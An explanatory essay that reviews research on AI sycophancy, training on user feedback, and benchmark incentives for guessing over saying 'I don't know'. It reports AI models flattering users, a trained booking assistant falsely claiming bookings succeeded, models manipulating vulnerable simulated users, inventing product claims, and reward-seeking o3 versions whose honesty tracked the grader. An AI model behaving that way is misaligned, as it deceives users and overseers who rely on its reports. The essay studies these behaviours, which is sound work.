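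It is unclear what people disliked about the objective version. Its prompt changed both its style and how often it agreed, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately in one experiment and found that a warm, human-like style did not significantly change ratings of quality or the intention to return. This suggests that warmth alone would not make up for disagreement, though a tactful objection might be received better than a merely friendly one. Naveed and Fain's participants may also have disliked losing confidence in their opinion, which happened in 14% of discussions with the objective version and 4% with the ordinary one.

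Users had little chance to see that the objective, less agreeable version was more reliable. Its greater accuracy showed up in benchmarks, while these participants were discussing questions of opinion, so they did not knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones. In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to improve emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

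A larger experiment also found that many people prefer affirmation when they can compare versions of a chatbot. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal problem with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than those who picked another version to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

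The neutral version was less agreeable than an off-the-shelf model, because the researchers removed affirming language from its replies in a second step. The experiment did not offer an off-the-shelf version, so it cannot show what level of agreeableness people prefer. Preferences did differ, as about 45% of people chose one of the two less agreeable versions.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency showed no significant upward trend among models released since 2024. The pattern is consistent with companies having found the level of agreement that users like, but similar training methods or deliberate efforts to limit sycophancy could also produce it. The comparison covers only first replies from models released before the paper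 appeared in May 2026.

If the suggestion is right, a developer gains nothing by making its model more agreeable but loses approval by making it much less so. How much a smaller reduction would cost depends on how approval falls. Suppose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance d from the preferred level:

loss = c × d²

After adjustment for differences between participants, Naveed and Fain's objective version scored 0.64 points lower for satisfaction than the ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary version is at the level users prefer. A version halfway between the two would then score 0.16 points lower than the ordinary one if dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that level, or 0.32 points lower if it grows in proportion to the distance. Naveed and Fain did not test any versions in between, so their data cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

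A developer could also choose which kind of sycophancy to reduce. Teaching a model to stick to correct facts might reduce approval only slightly if the model still acknowledges how the user feels. The developer could also offset some loss of approval by improving the model in other ways, since participants clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o.

### Do users notice sycophancy and leave?

Some users recognise sycophancy and act on it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users noticed stock praise at the start of answers. Some tested the chatbot by proposing bad ideas, comparing its answers with those of other models, or rephrasing a question to see whether the answer changed. One user, who relied on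 ChatGPT for a start-up, gave it weak business proposals and found that it supported them all.

Many users who noticed the problem wrote instructions asking for criticism or learned to skip the compliments. Others moved to a rival model or stopped using AI for personal matters. But some users wanted the affirmation, especially people dealing with trauma or loneliness. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9% expressed negative ones. They counted keywords in posts they had found by searching for terms related to sycophancy, so the figures don't show what share of ChatGPT's users notice it or how many leave.

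Flattery is probably the easiest form of sycophancy to notice, and too much of it can backfire. Noshin and colleagues cite an experiment in which agreement reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly, because people found it insincere. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after acknowledging that it was sycophantic. But a developer could address complaints about flattery by removing compliments and still leave one-sided arguments in place.

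Users may not notice less obvious kinds of sycophancy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users who mistake agreement for an independent opinion can prefer a sycophantic model even when they are trying to choose an accurate one.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains how even a careful reasoner could make this mistake. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural guess is even numbers that rise by two. A chatbot that follows this guess might next offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules.

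Suppose an example like this is ten times as likely under the narrower rule as under the true one. A user who starts out thinking the two rules equally likely should then be 91% confident in the wrong rule after one example and 99% confident after two. This reasoning would be sound if the chatbot had picked its examples without regard to the user's guess. The user is misled only because they don't know the chatbot picked examples to fit that guess.

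In the experiment, 29.5% of the people who saw random sequences of even numbers found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary version also raised people's confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one. Deliberate contradiction helped less than random examples. When the chatbot offered sequences that contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it when the chatbot confirmed their guesses.

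### Ratings, intentions, choices and retention

A developer's income depends on whether people keep using its model, but few of these experiments measure that. The table groups the main evidence by type.

| Type of evidence | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Naveed and Fain | Objective version rated lower, sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one |
| Stated intention | Cheng and colleagues | 13% more likely to return after approval than after disapproval |
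| Choice with possible consequences | Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic version kept 1.5 points less often |
| Staying in a three-week study | Ibrahim and colleagues | No significant difference between versions |

Ratings measure how a conversation felt, and a person can enjoy a conversation without needing another. People also face no consequences if they state an intention and don't follow it. The choices Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made are better evidence because they could have consequences, but only for one later conversation in a paid study. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants picked a favourite from three versions, and their choices had no such consequences.

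The three-week study comes closest to normal use. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of their three versions or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were supposed to complete 12 conversations about personal matters. People with the sycophantic version felt more understood than those with the neutral one, and the difference grew over the three weeks. They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, and reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

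About 16% of participants with a chatbot did not complete all 12 conversations, and this rate did not differ significantly between the versions. This does not rule out an effect of sycophancy on retention, because the study paid participants to take part and gave them a $10 bonus for finishing. People who found the challenging version tiresome therefore had a reason to continue that ordinary customers would not have.

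Batista and Griffiths' experiment gives a small hint that people leave when a chatbot stops confirming their ideas. Among participants whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, 1.8% failed to give a final confidence rating, compared with 16.1% of those who saw random sequences, the group most likely to find the rule. But the random sequences may have been confusing as well as unwelcome, and leaving a puzzle that takes about five minutes is much easier than giving up a chatbot used every day for work.

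## How does commercial feedback change what a model learns to say?

Developers use people's ratings of a chatbot to train models and to choose between them. If people favour agreement, training can make a model agree more often, and a developer can release the version that test users liked best. Customers can also switch from a blunt model to an agreeable one, which changes the answers they get even if neither model changes.

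Each of these needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment can show that training on approval makes a model less truthful without showing that customers would stop using a truthful one.

### From ratings to behaviour

A common way to collect preference feedback is to show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score r that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

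P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, partly because a reward model is unreliable on answers unlike those it learned from. If training works perfectly, the result is

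new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The smaller β is, the more the scores matter.

Suppose the man who put his family's savings into one company's shares asks a chatbot whether they are safe. Before training, the chatbot is equally likely to give a correct warning, which scores 1.0, or an agreeable wrong answer, which scores 0.6. With β = 0.1, training makes the correct answer about 55 times as likely as the wrong one (e⁴). If raters like agreement enough to add 0.5 to the wrong answer's score, it scores 1.1, and training instead makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the correct one (e¹).

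| Scores | Raters who prefer the correct answer | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct 1.0, agreeable 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| Correct 1.0, agreeable 1.1 | 48% | 27% |

The raters' preferences differ by only 12 percentage points between the two rows, but the model's answers differ by 71. This is because, under the two formulas, training multiplies the model's old odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 here. A slight majority for either agreement or the truth can therefore become a strong habit in the model.

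The effect also depends on how often the model gave each answer before training. If it had given the correct answer 100 times as often as the wrong one, the same bonus for agreement would still leave the correct answer ahead by about 37 to 1. Real training also stops short of the ideal result and usually combines several kinds of reward.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed people's choices between pairs of answers and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The paper also tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it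 still scored the sycophantic answer higher almost half the time.

Optimising answers for that reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others, and models were already somewhat sycophantic before this stage of training. The study is historical, but it established that a reward model can learn to favour agreement from ordinary ratings. Bare corrections did much worse than helpful ones, which suggests that making corrections more helpful is a partial remedy.

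### Training models to please an audience

Later experiments trained models on the reactions of simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had one language model play the users of services such as a therapy chatbot and a booking assistant, and trained another to get good ratings from them. When a technical fault prevented a booking, the trained assistant could learn to claim that the booking had succeeded. The user rated the conversation before discovering that there was no booking, so the ratings directly penalized honesty about the failure.

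In another version, only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate. The model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss this. Adding safety training sometimes helped but sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the individual user with an audience choosing between two competing messages. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different backgrounds, who read two messages, commented on them and chose one. One training method taught the models to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, and a second also taught them to predict the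 audience's comments.

The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% means the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or containing disinformation.

| Task and model | Trained version's win rate | Misleading messages before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
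| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases. Both models also produced more populist campaign statements and more posts that encouraged harmful behaviour, although they were instructed to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone material for a watch case. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

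The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look larger and tidier than this. They include a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation. The sales and vote gains are percentage points above an even split, while the rises in deception are relative to low starting rates. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000. Each pair also combines results from different training methods, and the election pair combines results from different models. In the sales task, training barely improved Qwen's sales but increased its misleading pitches by 40%.

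Another limitation is that the simulated audience saw only the two messages, not the product description or the news article, so an invented detail could make a message more attractive but could never count against it. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. Participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate in the simulation. Training had therefore made the pitches more appealing to real people, but the participants didn't buy anything or learn which claims were false.

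### Can comparing two answers favour the truth?

In theory, raters who want the truth can reward it even if they have less information than the model. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a rater who chooses between two chatbots. The right answer is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. One chatbot has the answer, the other has no information about it, and each is rewarded only for being chosen. The rater has an estimate of the answer that is off by at most ε and wants to choose the informed chatbot.

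The rater can rule out any answer that is more than ε from that rough idea. If only one answer remains, it must come from the informed chatbot. If both remain, the rater cannot tell them apart. Choosing by coin toss would encourage the uninformed chatbot to give middling answers, because these are the least likely to seem implausible. The rater can remove the advantage of middling answers by favoring the more extreme answer. The uninformed chatbot then does equally well with any answer, and the informed one does best by telling the truth.

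Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a longer debate between the chatbots, would help the rater identify the informed one more often. From their formulas, the rater chooses it with probability

1 − ε/2 + ε²/6

This is 67% when ε is 1, 79% when ε is 0.5, and 95% when ε is 0.1. Raters who know more about the subject therefore give much more accurate feedback, even though the informed chatbot is truthful in every case.

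The result holds only if raters break ties in favour of the answer that seemed less likely in advance, whereas the chatbot users in the previous section tended to favour answers that supported them. The rater in the model also gains nothing from being agreed with. When a user gives a thumbs-up to a single answer, there is no competitor whose answer could expose a mistake. Hörner and Onuchic cite earlier theory in which a lone speaker who wants to seem knowledgeable leans towards what the listener already believes.

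Relaxing some of the theory's assumptions shifts the uninformed chatbot's answers towards what the rater finds plausible, but the informed chatbot still tells the truth. The theory therefore predicts that sycophancy will appear where a model lacks knowledge. Naveed and Fain's results fit this prediction poorly, because their ordinary chatbot often gave up correct answers when users disputed them.

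### Learning to agree without a reward for agreement

Removing users' ratings from training does not necessarily prevent sycophancy. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small Qwen model on arithmetic questions with four answer options and rewarded it only for correct answers. Each question came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D." They varied how often the suggestions were right during training, from 10% to 90% of the time, and also trained a version without suggestions.

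They then tested each version on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. To measure the effect of a suggestion, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Suggestions had almost no effect on models trained on suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or on models trained without suggestions.

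The gap between 25% and 50% probably arises because a guess among four options is right 25% of the time. A model that cannot do the sum therefore doubles its reward by following suggestions that are right half the time, but gains nothing from suggestions that are right a quarter of the time. By the same logic, a model that could already solve 95% of the problems would lose reward by following suggestions that were right 90% of the time. So the result may not carry over to strong models on easy arithmetic, but even a strong model faces some questions on which its user is more likely to be right.

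Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can see in the answers themselves, it states that

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, T is the average of s across the model's answers, and ω is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A trait becomes more common whenever training, on average, makes the answers that show it more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward.

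In the example of the risky shares, s is 1 for the agreeable answer and 0 for the correct one. With the bonus for agreement, training multiplies the agreeable answer's probability by 1.46 and the correct answer's by 0.54. The covariance is 0.23, equal to the rise in agreement from 50% to 73%. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that the equation accounts for a change after it has happened and cannot forecast the rest of a training run. It could still help a developer notice during training that a model is becoming more sycophantic, even while its score for correctness rises.

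They suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that shows an unwanted trait. In the shares example, a penalty above 0.1 would give the correct answer the highest reward again. The trait is hard to define, because a penalty on all agreement would also teach the model to contradict users who are right.

### Learning what the grader wants

Training might spread a more general habit of working out what will score well with whatever grades the model's answers, such as a reward model or a set of software tests, and producing that. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same total computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

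As a simplified example, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training steps. If all the steps use one task, every step can reinforce a trick that works only on that task. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, only ten steps can reinforce each such trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce the habit of satisfying the grader. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training let reward-seeking dominate even when it was initially rare.

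Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a real model had developed this habit. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a compact style of Python code, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse.

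The difference in how often the two copies used the compact style shows whose preference they followed. For example, if the copy whose grader supposedly liked the style used it 70% of the time and the other copy used it 30% of the time, the "grader gap" would be 40 percentage points. Using two opposite copies rules out the possibility that the documents merely made one style come to mind more easily.

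The grader gap tended to grow from early to late in the run. The gaps stayed small when the documents set other authorities against each other and left the grader out. To check the method, the researchers measured a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

They then taught some copies of o3 that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught other copies the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had been taught the grader rewarded than the early version's did.

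A model like this would be candid mainly when it predicted that candour would score well. It could pass an honesty test it recognised and then mislead customers if it predicted that they would reward good news. But the experiment did not involve customer ratings, and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a commercial model would normally receive.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on a model with different training, so the result limits how far the original finding generalises but does not refute it for o3.

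Reinforcement learning can also make models more broadly truthful when it rewards truthfulness. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in areas such as health, science and education, rewarding traits that included truthfulness and awareness of risk. The models improved on most of the alignment benchmarks the team used.

The evidence that training can select against truthful answers is strong, because several experiments changed the reward or the training data and then measured the model's behaviour. The evidence is weaker for models in everyday use, because their developers rarely publish their rewards or how they weight them. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 54 commercial models found no significant upward trend in one-sided answers since 2024, so if this pressure exists, something may be counteracting it.

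### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described in some detail how feedback affected one of its commercial models. On April 24, 2025, it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of a user and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

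Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The formula for trained models shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the correct answer's score starts 0.4 higher, β is 0.1, and each of three changes adds 0.15 to the agreeable answer's score.

| Changes included | Correct answer's lead | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 98% |
| One | 0.25 | 92% |
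| Two | 0.10 | 73% |
| Three | −0.05 | 38% |

A team that tested each change alone would see a drop from 98% to 92% each time, which it might accept in exchange for other improvements. But all three changes together would make the wrong answer more likely than the correct one.

This account of the cause is plausible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up reward. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

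The decision to release the update is better documented. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who received the update seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model before release thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite their impressions because of the positive signals from users.

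Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that users in the A/B tests were also more likely to come back to the new version each day. If so, the tests suggest that people return more often to a more sycophantic model, which the experiments in the previous section could not establish. But the update changed several things, so sycophancy may not have been the reason they returned.

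By Sunday, April 27, two days after the update had reached everyone, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also changed how it approves releases, promising to treat problems with hallucination, deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before its general release. These commitments give users' ratings less weight in release decisions, but OpenAI still decides how much testers' doubts should count against a popular model.

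OpenAI's account is good evidence that a release decision can favour a more sycophantic model, because the company admitted an embarrassing mistake and explained how it had made the choice. But this is a single case that lasted only a few days. It became public because the sycophancy was obvious, and a smaller increase might have passed the same tests without attracting complaints.

### Demand for GPT-4o and targets for growth

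In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had designed to be less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts intended to provoke sycophancy had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some described losing a companion. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It soon made GPT-5 warmer too, and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

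The protest shows that some customers would pay to keep an older model that was less capable and more sycophantic than its replacement, though not necessarily because it was sycophantic. Some missed GPT-4o's tone or creative writing, and others objected to losing, without warning, a tool they had built their work around. OpenAI treated warmth and agreement as separable when it changed GPT-5's tone.

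The complaints also came from a self-selected group of users. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because free users could no longer choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it manually. Still, it suggests that most users who could have kept GPT-4o switched to newer models. A developer that listened mainly to its most vocal customers could therefore misjudge what the rest wanted.

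Pressure for growth can affect a developer's choices even when few customers leave. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025. He told staff that the company faced unusually strong competition and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a target with faster answers or new features, and the reporting does not show that OpenAI sacrificed accuracy to meet it. But the target gives staff a reason to favour whatever brings users back, whether or not it is good for them.

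Competition between models would probably act more slowly than training. Suppose a blunt model and an agreeable one start with the same number of customers and gain no new ones. The blunt model keeps 94% of its customers each month and the agreeable one keeps 95%. After a year, the agreeable model has about 53% of the remaining customers. In the earlier example, one round of training made 73% of the answers agreeable with only a 52% majority among raters.

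Experiments on user demand gave mixed results, so it is uncertain whether sycophancy gains or loses market share. The evidence that it gains share is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can spread through training or a release decision. The most useful evidence would be A/B tests that changed only how readily a model agrees with users, then tracked subscriptions for several months. Developers could run such tests, but none appears to have published one.

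## Why do tests and raters reward a confident guess over "I don't know"?

Developers compare models on users' ratings and on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will tend to outscore one with the same knowledge that answers "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence.

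Their account starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. The model learns spelling well because it follows constantly recurring patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. In a simplified setting, they proved that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

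A finished model could still avoid these errors by saying it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't teach models to do this because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing.

### When does guessing pay?

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with probability p of being right averages p points by answering and none by abstaining, so to maximize its score it should always answer. Even a random guess at a birthday, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than abstaining.

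Now suppose each wrong answer costs L points. The expected score from answering becomes

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only when the model's chance of being right exceeds some threshold t should therefore set the penalty at

L = t/(1 − t)

The table shows what a model can expect from answering.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 40% likely to be right | Expected score if 80% likely to be right |
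|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual rule) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

With a threshold of 75%, a model that is 40% likely to be right should abstain, although the usual rule would have given it 0.4 points on average for guessing. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2.)

Penalties for errors are an old idea, and some university entrance exams use them. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution as a student would. They also want the best-known benchmarks to do this, because a separate test for hallucination has little influence if the main tests still reward guessing.

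### Two models on the same questions

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

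The newer model abstained on some questions it could have got right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument published in *Nature*, reports a similar comparison with GPT-5-mini. Without scoring instructions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers would earn credit, it almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It also overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2% right under the same instruction.

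Giving up abstention therefore produced about one extra right answer for every ten extra wrong ones. Abstaining was better for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than about a tenth of what they gain from a right one. The result also fits Blackwell's theorem, since a model that knows when it is unsure can still guess on request, while a model without that knowledge can't choose to abstain only when it is unsure.

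### A fix that lowers the headline score

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from reducing hallucinations. They asked four models every SimpleQA question twice and had a model abstain if its two answers were inconsistent. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring.

| | Accuracy before and after the fix | Score with a penalty of 1, before and after |
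|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The fix lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when errors were penalized. For Grok 4, it cut wrong answers from about 47% to 15% of all questions and right answers by 13 percentage points. A developer choosing between the two versions by accuracy would reject the fix.

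When the question stated the scoring rule, the fix helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the researchers used a different fix, and the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The result at zero therefore shows that a model can use a second attempt to suit the stated rule, not that abstaining can raise accuracy.

These experiments show what the scores reward, but not how much of today's hallucination the scores cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two empirically. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence models through developers, who use them to choose training data, methods and models. The effect is more direct when a benchmark also supplies the training reward. *The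 Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a model in training gets no reward for any reply without the right number.

### How do benchmarks score abstention in late 2026?

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions imply a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

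The most prominent exception is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and leaves the score unchanged for an abstention. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added the benchmark to version 4.0 of its main index and removed MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that gives no credit for abstaining.

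The penalty for wrong answers changes which model comes first. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
| Abstained or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
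| Net score | 46 | 54 |

A penalty of 1 does not always favour the cautious model. When Gemini 3 Pro took first place on this benchmark in late 2025, The Decoder reported that it gave a false answer to 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A model with that rate still scores above zero if it gets more than 47% of the questions right.

Between April and November 2026, the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' figures rose from 57% to 68% and the lowest hallucination rate fell from 17% to 4%, although the company removed the easiest questions during that time. Developers can evidently build models that guess less, but the figures don't show whether this benchmark prompted them to.

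*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also re-scored published results with penalties for wrong answers, and found eight pairs of models that swapped places at penalties below 2.3. In one pair, a model with 16% accuracy overtook one with 39% at a penalty of 0.83. The paper notes that a high enough penalty is bound to cause some reversal, so the useful finding is how small a penalty was enough.

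Benchmarks for particular products can penalize errors more harshly. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, and subtracts four points for an error, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark, work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, though an agent that submits nothing presumably scores no better.

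Penalizing wrong answers makes less sense where users can easily discover that an attempt has failed. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that might not work can be useful in programming. A developer can run doubtful code to see whether it passes the tests, but a reader who doubts a date has to look it up, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

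### What do people make of hedged answers?

Human raters can also reward false confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined ratings used to train earlier models and found that raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Reward models can learn this bias the same way they learn a preference for agreement.

The same researchers showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers to difficult questions about capital cities, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on answers nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and did the same for plain statements such as "The answer is". They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. Removing hedges from a model's answers can therefore increase users' trust almost as much as adding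 expressions of certainty.

Misplaced confidence also did lasting harm. In a separate game of 50 questions, new participants saw whether each answer was right and lost a point whenever they relied on a wrong one. Five confident errors by the chatbot in the first 20 questions lowered their scores, which stayed lower in later rounds, when its confidence was reliable again. Ratings collected after a single answer would not measure this lasting effect.

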